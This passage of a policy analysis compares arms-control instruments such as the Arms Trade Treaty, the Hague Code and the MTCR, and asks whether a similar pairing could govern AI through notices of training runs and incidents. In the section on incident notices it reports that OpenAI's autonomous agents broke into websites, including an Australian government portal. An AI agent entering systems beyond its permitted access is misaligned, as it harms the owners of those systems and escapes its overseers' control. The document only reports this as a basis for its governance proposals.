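UN embargoes bind every country, so a legal duty evidently does not guarantee a measurable result. The difference may arise because EU governments coordinate their export policies more closely, or because the UN often embargoes countries at war, where much of the trade goes unrecorded. In either case, the ATT probably has less effect than an EU embargo, because an embargo forbids sales to a named buyer, whereas Article 7 leaves the exporting country to judge the risk.

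Social Europe's *Arms exports and human rights* (2023) argues that EU rules affect whether member states' arms exports follow values or interests. If so, the rules have this effect even though the EU's joint working group cannot overrule a national decision (Euronews, 2026). But EU governments share notices of refused licences, and the ATT does not require this, so the evidence does not easily apply to the treaty.

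The ATT's effect is also hard to estimate from the data. *Actor Heterogeneity and Explained Variance in Network Models* (2022), which analysed 407 trading links among 163 countries in 2016, notes the delay between ordering arms and receiving them. A warship licensed in 2012 and delivered in 2016 would appear in the statistics as a post-treaty transfer, though nobody had assessed the sale under the treaty.

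Effects on the small arms trade are even harder to measure. *Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading* (2019) used figures for 1992 to 2014 and found that past trade strongly predicted later trade, so even a real change in policy might take years to show. It also found that some of the zeros in the data were implausible, meaning that the two countries had probably traded without anyone recording it. This underreporting could bias a study against the treaty, because a new member has to start reporting and its recorded exports may rise even if its real exports fall.

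Licence denials would be more direct evidence than sales, but few governments publish them. UNIDIR's *Arms Trade Treaty Reporting on Small Arms Transfers* treats reporting them as an additional national practice that the treaty does not require.

### New laws and what governments did with them

Changes in the law are easier to see than changes in exports. The Stimson Center credits the Arms Trade Treaty with prompting many countries to adopt or improve arms-trade regulations, "likely raising the day-to-day standards of global arms transfers". A 2019 study by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy found that States Parties generally implemented the prohibitions in Article 6 through national law and policy. Exporting states handled Article 7 in many different ways, although their criteria on human rights and the laws of war were similar or nearly identical. The study did not examine which exports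 they approved.

A country that tightens its gun controls may be responding to the ATT or to another agreement. UNIDIR's *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (2026) reviews information that governments provide under several agreements, including two UN instruments from 2001, the Programme of Action on Small Arms and the Firearms Protocol.

Canada's case is clearer, because its parliament changed the export law so that the country could join the ATT in 2019. Officials previously considered human rights as a matter of policy, but the minister must now refuse a permit if there is a "substantial risk" of the harms listed in Article 7. The law also regulates brokers.

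The new test did not end Canada's most disputed sales. The government stopped approving new permits for Saudi Arabia in 2018 but resumed in April 2020, after a review found no substantial risk that the country would misuse Canadian armoured vehicles. A year later the government cancelled 29 permits for Türkiye because Azerbaijan had used Canadian drone sensors in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Canada said this broke Türkiye's assurances about their use, which would have been a good reason to cancel the permits even without the treaty. Canada began considering such exports again in January 2024, after Türkiye approved Sweden's membership of NATO.

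### Arms for the wars in Yemen and Sudan

The Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in March 2015, three months after the ATT entered into force. The United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy were among the treaty's first members, and all four kept supplying arms to coalition members.

Some parties to the Arms Trade Treaty have temporarily stopped some arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Germany halted most of its exports there in late 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Italy revoked licences for bombs and missiles to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in January 2021 and lifted the ban in 2023. The United Kingdom suspended new licences after a court ruling and then resumed issuing them, which Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade* counts among the treaty's mixed results.

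The treaty probably deserves little credit for these pauses. Khashoggi's murder had nothing to do with the risk that Saudi Arabia would misuse German weapons, and Italy already had a 1990 law restricting exports to countries at war. The United States, which has no duties under the ATT, also suspended bomb sales to Saudi Arabia in 2021 and resumed them in 2024. According to a 360info article, arms exports follow demand unless a sale causes huge political damage. Yemen fits that description fairly well, though the treaty may have added a little to the damage by giving critics a standard to cite.

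Most arms have reached the war in Sudan indirectly. In November 2024 Amnesty International reported that armoured vehicles made in the United Arab Emirates and fitted with a French defensive system were in use there. In May 2025 it identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers, which it said the Emirates had almost certainly passed on to the Rapid Support Forces, the militia fighting Sudan's army. The Emirates deny arming the militia. France and China are States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, while the Emirates have only signed it.

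These discoveries do not prove that France or China broke the treaty. An exporter may have approved a sale to the Emirates before the war began in April 2023, or before it had any reason to suspect diversion. That defence weakened in January 2024, when UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur described reports of Emirati supplies to the militia as credible. Since then, any State Party selling the Emirates weapons the militia could use has had a public warning to consider in its risk assessment.

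The Arms Trade Treaty's meetings rarely address actual arms transfers. The Stimson Center described "minimal discussion of actual arms transfers" at a preparatory meeting for the 2024 conference, and in 2026 delegations expressed concern about Sudan but did not agree on any follow-up.

### Fewer missile states, but more types of missile

The fall in the number of states with ballistic missiles, from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, is weak evidence that the Hague Code works. Many states retired Soviet-era missiles that were wearing out regardless of whether their owners had subscribed to the Code. A few countries with large programmes added new types. Brockmann and Héau also report that more states, and a few armed groups, have begun making their own missiles, partly to avoid export controls.

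Libya comes closest to a success. It subscribed to the Code in 2002, and in December 2003 it agreed to give up missiles that could carry 500 kg over 300 km, which are the MTCR's thresholds. But it agreed to this in secret talks with the United States and the United Kingdom that also covered its nuclear and chemical weapons, at a time when it was trying to get sanctions lifted.

Brockmann and Héau conclude that the Code's effect on proliferation is "difficult to discern". They also think its focus on ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction is increasingly outdated, because missile technology now includes hypersonic gliders that manoeuvre on their way to the target.

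The evidence on launch notifications is somewhat better. Brockmann and Héau cite an American Minuteman III missile test in August 2022 as an example of the system working during the war in Ukraine. Russia would probably have received notice of that test anyway under its 1988 agreement with the United States, but the Code also informed more than 140 other countries, most of which have no such agreement. The notice could be useful to a country like Norway or Japan, which might see a missile on its radar, even if it did nothing to reduce the number of missiles.

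### Russia's missiles and the Code's promises

Russia has subscribed to the Hague Code since 2002. According to the European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026), Russia fired 13 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in early January 2026, along with an Oreshnik, a newer medium-range missile that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. It used an Oreshnik again in May, a few days before the subscribers met in Vienna. The EU also accuses Russia of receiving ballistic missiles from North Korea and Iran.

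Much of this conduct falls outside the Code.

| Russia's actual or alleged conduct | What the Hague Code asks of a subscriber |
|---|---|
| Firing ballistic missiles at Ukraine | Notice of launches, but no limit on using missiles in war |
| Developing and deploying the Oreshnik | "Maximum possible restraint" |
| Acquiring missiles from North Korea and Iran | A general promise to curb proliferation, but no specific ban on buying |
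| Paying for them with money or missile technology | No support for missile programmes in countries that breach disarmament treaties |

Attacks on civilians violate the laws of war, which apply to Russia whether or not it subscribes to the Code. It is less clear whether the Code's rule on giving notice of launches applies in wartime. The text makes no exception for war, but few governments would warn an enemy of an attack, and the United States reserved the right not to when it subscribed. Russia gave the United States about 30 minutes' notice through their bilateral channel before the first Oreshnik strike in November 2024, but a Russian spokesman said it had no obligation to do so.

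The Oreshnik is harder to reconcile with the Code, since developing a new nuclear-capable missile is hard to describe as restraint. But each government decides for itself how much restraint is possible, and Russia can say that its security requires the weapon.

Russia's purchases of North Korean missiles raise the most serious question, because they give money and combat experience to a programme that the Code was partly meant to stop. American and South Korean officials have warned that Russia may provide advanced technology in return. Russia might answer that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and so is not breaching it, although many governments do not accept that withdrawal as valid. Russia could not make the same argument about Iran, which still belongs to the treaty.

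UN Security Council resolutions are a much firmer basis for the complaint, because they forbid every country to buy arms from North Korea. Russia voted for those resolutions, but in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance. A government willing to do that is unlikely to change course because of a politically binding code. MTCR membership has not restrained Russia either, since the club's guidelines cover what members export but little of what they buy.

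### What the clubs and the open instruments gave each other

The open instruments draw heavily on the clubs' work, including the first draft of the Hague Code and the munitions list that many ATT members use. Most of the States Parties known to regulate parts also belong to Wassenaar or the EU, which suggests that the treaty works best where another body has already established controls.

The open instruments provide things that a club cannot. Because the ATT is a public standard, critics can use it against a government without knowing what that government told other suppliers in private. Impakter notes, for example, that the treaty has helped the UN committee on discrimination against women to raise the issue of how small arms affect women and girls. The Hague Code gives launch notices to countries that no supplier club would admit.

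The open instruments are also easier for outsiders to join. CAVR's *Broader Benefits of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2018), a guide for governments considering membership, says that states can join "as they are" and then draw on assistance. The clubs, by contrast, require a candidate to show effective controls before the members will consider it.

The Small Arms Survey (2014) reported a hope that the ATT would bring exporters outside the control regimes under common standards. China is the most important test. The treaty now requires it to assess the risks of its arms exports, an obligation Wassenaar could not have imposed, but its record in Myanmar suggests that the requirement has made little difference.

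There is less evidence that the open instruments have made the clubs work better. They were supposed to make supplier controls more legitimate, but 105 countries still voted for China's resolution on peaceful uses in 2024. Subscribing to the Code may have helped India join the MTCR, though American support probably mattered more. A licensing official could in principle use a country's missile declaration to judge a request for rocket parts, but the declarations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any official has done so.

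Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery, including missiles. A country outside the MTCR that adopts the club's list may be doing so to comply with that resolution, and the Hague Code may have played no part in the decision.

### The argument that a weak code gives cover

Some critics think a weak open instrument is worse than none, because a government can gain a member's reputation without changing its behaviour. Bromund and Mosley (2023) make this case in *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that has long opposed the ATT. They argue that China joined in 2020 to win praise during the pandemic and never intended to change its exports. They say it has since repeatedly armed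 governments that used its weapons to commit crimes against humanity.

The Small Arms Survey found that compromises made in negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty had left "few unqualified legal obligations", so a government can approve a dubious sale and still claim to have followed the procedure. Research on human-rights treaties, which Saldner reviews, has found that governments with poor records are often quick to join.

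Saldner's own results suggest the opposite for the ATT, whose early ratifiers had better records than the states that stayed out. The critics would also need to show more than that China's exports did not change. Membership works as cover only if it also protects China from criticism or leads other governments to trust it more, and there is little sign of either. UN investigators and Amnesty International have continued to name Chinese weapons, and they can now add that China has a legal duty to assess such sales. Subscribing to the Hague Code has not protected Russia from criticism either, since the EU condemned Russia's missile attacks at the Code's own annual meeting.

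The argument about cover may apply better to exporters with good reputations. During the war in Yemen, British ministers regularly defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that the United Kingdom had one of the most robust export-control systems in the world. Members of parliament had more reason to believe this claim than a similar one from China. The political scientist Jennifer Erickson, whose research Saldner also reviewed, found that fear of a scandal can make governments more careful about arms sales, but only where campaigners are active and the government publishes enough for them to discover a bad sale.

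## Whether AI could use a club paired with an open code

Nobody has created an MTCR or a Hague Code for artificial intelligence (AI), but governments have built pieces of both. Companies make the most capable AI systems through training runs, in which thousands of specialized chips process huge amounts of data for weeks or months. The result is a file of numbers called the model's weights, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. These are the main pieces at the end of 2026:

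| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The United States, with Japan and the Netherlands for chipmaking machines | Apply their own licensing laws |
| Network of government AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU, Kenya and Singapore | Nothing binding; they compare ways of testing models |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Publish a yearly report that does not prescribe policy |
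| UN global dialogue | Any UN member | Nothing binding |
| UN exchanges on military AI | Any UN member | Nothing binding |
| Hiroshima Process reports | Companies that volunteer | Answer a questionnaire, which the public can read |
| US-China incident channel | The two governments | Warn each other of serious incidents |

### Chip controls and testing institutes

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking machines the next year. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments acting together can cut off much of the supply. MTCR members no longer have that much control over missile technology. But the governments that control chip exports have no common list, no admission procedure and no agreed way to tell one another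 about refusals, so they are not yet a supplier club. In December 2025, the United States, Japan, South Korea and other partners signed Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI, but it did not create a common list either.

The United States also acts alone. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). American policy may not last, since President Trump suggested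 the same week that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

The government institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not among the founders. The network does not decide who may buy chips. Singapore, a founding member, is one of the five countries in the November rule, so its work on testing did not exempt it.

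### The open forums

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025. Both deal only with non-military AI. The United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's membership in February 2026. The first dialogue was planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

In November 2026 Russia put a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The committee passed it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while CNews reports 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the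 resolution in December.

A Russian diplomat, Dmitry Chumakov, said the text was meant to widen developing countries' access to AI and prevent a few companies and states from monopolizing it. This resembles the peaceful-use objection to missile controls. Many countries voted against the AI text for procedural reasons. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said so directly, and the EU complained that the draft would influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. The vote therefore does not show that 57 countries oppose sharing the technology.

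The United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI the same year. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

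The same two countries sponsor a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In 2024 the First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States switched to voting against it, and the result was 163 to 5. In explaining its vote, the United States warned of "creating a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. A resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons had less support, passing the full Assembly in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

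The military-AI resolution led to a three-day discussion in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected anything binding. Participants agreed to continue the discussions but on little else.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are further along but have not produced rules. They take place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), while the United States, Israel and Russia objected. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years working on a possible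 accord and left open whether it would be binding.

Under the Hiroshima Process, the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023 for organizations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has collected and published developers' answers about how they identify risks, secure their systems and test them. About 20 organizations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. The answers resemble the Hague Code's annual declarations, except that anyone can read them. Companies choose how much to disclose, and nobody checks what they report.

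### The American and Chinese incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the channel rests on parallel announcements by the two governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

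Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

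### What others have proposed

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who has worked on AI policy at OpenAI, proposed something close to a club with benefits for outsiders. The United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of chips to keep non-members from undercutting the rules. He took the idea from Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted safeguards. He chose to start with a club because the allies already dominate the chip supply, which gives them bargaining power.

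*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes combining an open body with trade penalties. The body would certify countries, rather than companies, that enforce agreed safety standards. Participating countries would refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries, or to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. The proposal draws on civil aviation, where countries accept common standards partly because airlines need access to foreign airports. It would put more pressure on countries to join than the Hague Code or the ATT, neither of which penalizes a country for staying out.

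Others would begin with a universal body. Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), separated building scientific agreement from setting and monitoring standards. The UN panel now works on scientific agreement, but no global body sets and monitors standards. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect them. Since July 2025 China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wants to base in Shanghai.

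Matthijs Maas argued in 2019 that the history of nuclear weapons gives some grounds for optimism about arms control for military AI, because shared norms and expert communities helped slow a technology that many states wanted. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use the nuclear comparison more aggressively in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and expect rival powers to deter any rush for dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects.

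Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject non-proliferation as a model in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that restrictions would be hard to enforce because the knowledge to build AI is widespread and costs keep falling, and that concentrating AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse. Their argument counts against a club but hardly against an open code, since they also want governments to collect better information about AI incidents and risks.

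Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to hold talks with China, but that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A politically binding code would require much less of states than a treaty, so Chan's forecast does not rule out a code.

None of these proposals is modelled on the Hague Code or the ATT, but those of O'Keefe and Trager come closest to pairing a club with an open code. Both offer outsiders more than the missile club did and require more of them.

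### Who would write the code

The G7 countries, which founded the MTCR, also wrote the Hiroshima code. Turning that code, or a new text by the same governments, into an open code for states would be quick, as the Hague Code was. It would also draw the same complaint as the Hague Code from countries that had no part in drafting it.

The complaint would probably be louder over AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews. Many of the 79 countries that voted for Russia's text could make the same argument about a code from chipmakers.

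A consensus negotiation would satisfy the critics but could take decades, judging by the talks on autonomous weapons. Any of the 128 parties to those talks can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. The General Assembly could adopt a text by vote, as it did with the ATT, but the likely result is a large majority without the countries that matter most for AI. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports one such majority, and it did not change the positions of the United States or Russia in Geneva.

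The Hague Code's method of letting a draft stand unless everyone agreed to change it falls between the two. It needs a sponsor that others trust to write the draft. The Netherlands and South Korea are plausible, because both make products essential to the chip supply chain and their military-AI resolution had 63 co-sponsors when they introduced it in 2025. Adding a large buyer such as Brazil would help more than any change in the wording. Brazil has stayed out of the Hague Code partly because of how others wrote it, but it was one of seven countries that proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons.

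Broad support for an open code would still hide disagreements. India voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept obligations under human-rights law in armed conflicts, according to *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), published by its Permanent Mission to the UN. Drafters who wanted India's support would have to leave out human-rights law, and some European governments would object.

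### Illustration: notice of a large training run

The four fields of a Hague Code launch notice could be adapted to a large training run. Suppose an American company plans to train a general-purpose model at a data centre in Malaysia, using 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform up to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, and the company expects to use 40 per cent of that capacity on average. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

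100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations

In this invented case, the four fields might become:

| Missile notice | Training-run notice | What outsiders could observe | What it might reveal to competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic class | General-purpose model, 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> calculations | A rough upper limit, from the size and power supply of the site | Little, if the band is wide; an exact figure would help them estimate the budget |
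| Launch window | Begins in the first half of March, for about three months | Very little | The likely release date |
| Launch area | Southern Malaysia | The buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Which data centre the company rents, if few are large enough |
| Direction of flight | Intended uses, such as writing software or designing drugs | Nothing until the company releases the model or somebody leaks the plan | Its product strategy |

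The location is the easiest field to check. A site with 100,000 chips would need well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph its construction. But the same chips can serve paying customers one week and train a new model the next, so a satellite image would show that the company could carry out the run but not whether it had started.

The last field carries over to AI least well. Radar can confirm a rocket's direction within minutes, but even an honest statement of purpose from a company may give other governments little information, because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. A second notice, sent after training, would be more informative. In it, the company could state which dangerous abilities it had tested for, whether it found any, and whether it planned to publish the weights. The US-Russian memorandum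 of 2000 similarly provided for notices before and after a launch.

The threshold would also need a rule against splitting up a model's training. At this speed the company would pass 10<sup>26</sup> calculations after about 29 days. If each run counted separately, it could stop after 28 days, save the model and continue training it in a new run. Counting all the training that went into one model would prevent this, although officials would have to trust the company's records.

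Governments send the notices under the Hague Code, but AI companies have the information that a notice would need. The American government would therefore need a law requiring companies to report to it. President Biden imposed a similar requirement by executive order in October 2023, covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU still has such a rule, with a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission could use part of that information in a notice to other governments, but EU confidentiality rules would limit what it could share.

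Malaysia would be a poor substitute as the sender because it could confirm that the data centre exists and which company rents it, but could not see what the chips were doing. Its notice might still be the only one available if the tenant were Chinese and China had not joined the code. The sensible arrangement is for the developer's home government to send the full notice and for the host government to confirm the site.

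It is less clear what such a notice would achieve. A launch notice can prevent a false alarm, but no government has to decide within minutes how to respond to a training run. Advance notice could give others a few months to ask for testing or to strengthen their computer defences. A rival could also learn from it where to spy, or where to commit sabotage if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about how the great powers will behave. Posting the notice on a confidential website would not keep the location secret for long, because 145 governments would have access.

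### A notice of an AI incident

An incident notice more closely resembles the Hague Code. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche imagined similar agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. As quoted by The Straits Times, he thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The main purpose of launch notices was to prevent such false alarms.

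An incident notice could also be short. It might give the company's name, the systems its agents had entered, the time, an official to call, and whether the agents were still running. This would embarrass the company but reveal few trade secrets. But incidents are unplanned, so the notice can only come afterwards, perhaps from a company that does not yet understand what happened. OpenAI would have to tell the US government before the government could notify anyone else.

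The channel between the United States and China would be no use to Australia, because it would alert only those two governments, while an American company's AI agents can enter a computer in any country. This is the best argument for opening an incident channel to every country, and it does not require agreement on what counts as a dangerous model.

### What outsiders would gain

The Hague Code offers its subscribers little beyond access to one another's reports. An AI code could offer its members more, such as incident warnings, training for officials, early access to test results, or easier licences for chips.

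Easier access to chips would be the strongest incentive to join an AI code. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would have a reason to join if subscribers no longer needed a licence for each shipment. Brazil and Indonesia have resisted the Hague Code for more than twenty years, and in that time it has offered them no comparable benefit.

But an offer of chips would change the code. The United States required licences for chip exports to these five countries because it feared that Chinese companies would use the chips remotely. It would want proof that data centres checked their customers, and it might want inspections too. Joining would then take much more than sending a diplomatic note to Vienna, and the suppliers would in effect decide who qualified. There is also a risk that governments would sign the code to get the chips and ignore the rest of it.

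Technical help is a safer offer. When Zambia abstained on the Russian resolution, it mentioned the lack of secured funding for poor countries to take part properly in the next global dialogue. The ATT's trust fund and sponsorship programme have dealt with the same kind of problem on a small scale. An AI fund could pay for officials to attend meetings and learn to test models, which would cost little compared with a data centre. The fund would not satisfy governments that want the technology itself.

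### Who would check

Foreign radars provide some check on the Hague Code's launch notices, but an AI code would have no equivalent. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, reviews alternatives including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs and financial records, whistleblowers, inspections of data centres, and devices built into the chips. The methods that need no cooperation can find large facilities but give little evidence about how companies use them.

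Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were training. The developer would later describe how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the results matched the saved records. Inspectors would also need to know where all the relevant chips were, so the method would depend on the suppliers' sales records. The club would then give the open code a way to check what subscribers reported, which the MTCR never gave the Hague Code. No government has agreed to such a system.

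Sales records could help even without special chips. If suppliers had sold 100,000 chips to a site and the host government reported one training run on 20,000, the other governments could ask about the remaining 80,000. Those chips might be serving customers, so the gap would not prove that anyone had broken a promise.

The government institutes could test finished models, and some companies already let them. The institutes are better placed to do this than the UN panel, which assesses published science and has no right to enter a laboratory. But most of the network's founders are American allies, and China is unlikely to accept an American or British verdict on a Chinese model. Bessent's suggestion that the United States and China share testing methods is more practical, because two laboratories that use the same test can compare results without handing over a model.

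### If the United States or China stays out

The Hague Code has survived without China because Russia and the United States, the other large missile powers, both joined. AI development is more concentrated. American and Chinese companies train most of the largest models, so many members of a code without either country would have nothing to declare.

The United States currently looks more likely to refuse. Trump told the November summit in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Xi has called for shared rules and technical standards. But China has refused since 2002 to make its missile notices compulsory, so its general support for AI governance is weak evidence that it would report its own training runs.

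A bilateral agreement could cover much of the gap. But as with American and Russian launch notices, other countries would not see what the two governments exchanged unless those governments agreed early to share warnings that concern others.

An AI code would have one advantage over the Hague Code if the United States did not join. American companies want European customers, and EU law requires any company that offers a sufficiently large model in the EU to notify the Commission, wherever the company is based. The EU therefore gets some information about American models whatever the American government decides, whereas missile makers never had to file launch notices to sell in Europe. The EU requirement does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use or that an army trains.

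### How AI differs from missiles and arms

Private companies develop the leading AI models, whereas governments own most ballistic missiles, but the Hague Code and the ATT also cover private companies' products. New Zealand sends notices of the launches that Rocket Lab, a private company, makes from its territory, and private firms make most of the weapons that the ATT covers. Many countries, however, do not require a licence to develop AI. An AI company can usually start a training run without telling anyone, whereas a rocket company cannot legally launch without telling its government. Each subscriber would therefore have to pass a law before it had anything to report.

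Copying is a more serious difference. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A buyer with a copy never needs a second delivery. The clubs already have trouble with intangible transfers, and the ATT does not cover them. In January 2025 the United States introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Such controls normally exempt published information, so they do not cover a model that its developer has released for anyone to download.

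Supporters of chip controls reply that weights are of limited use without hardware. Someone with a stolen model can run one copy on a few machines, but running it for millions of people, or improving it substantially, takes a data centre. This reply is reasonable if the concern is national power, but weak if it is a terrorist or criminal who needs only one copy. To prevent that kind of misuse, the supplier has to protect the weights before they leak, which neither export licences nor notices between governments would ensure.

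AI development has no visible event like a rocket launch, so other governments could not easily check notices given under an open code. This weakens the code more than the club. A government could fairly easily hide an AI project in an existing data centre, while a company with thousands of employees would find it somewhat harder because they change jobs and talk. Advocates of verification answer that chips are numerous, expensive and traceable from the factory. Tracing works while few factories make them, but if China becomes self-sufficient in advanced chips, foreign suppliers will have no sales records to compare with its reports.

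AI also changes much faster than missile technology. The MTCR's payload and range thresholds go back to 1983 and still make sense because nuclear warheads have not become much lighter. A threshold measured in calculations goes out of date as developers find ways to get the same performance with fewer of them. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the new model would no longer require notice.

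Subscribers could let a technical committee lower the computing-power threshold each year, but a falling threshold would cover more and more ordinary companies. They could instead base the notice on what a model can do, which is closer to the danger, but this would depend on tests that also go out of date, and a company would know only after training whether it had to report. The best compromise may be to use computing power to decide who must run the tests and the test results to decide who must send a notice. Even this would need a body that could change the rules without every subscriber's consent, and the Hague Code has no such body.

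Most AI is civilian. The same model can help a student with an essay and an intruder with a computer attack, so an export control on AI affects hospitals and banks as well as armies. The Hague Code handled a smaller version of this problem, with space launch vehicles, by asking for notices of peaceful launches too. An AI code based on notices would likewise not stop anyone from using the technology, and it would not have to decide whether a training run was civilian or military. But every country uses AI, while only a few launch satellites, so far more countries would have something to lose if a code for sharing information later became a reason to refuse them chips. The Hague Code's drafters removed wording on help with peaceful uses, but such wording would be much harder to leave out of an AI code.
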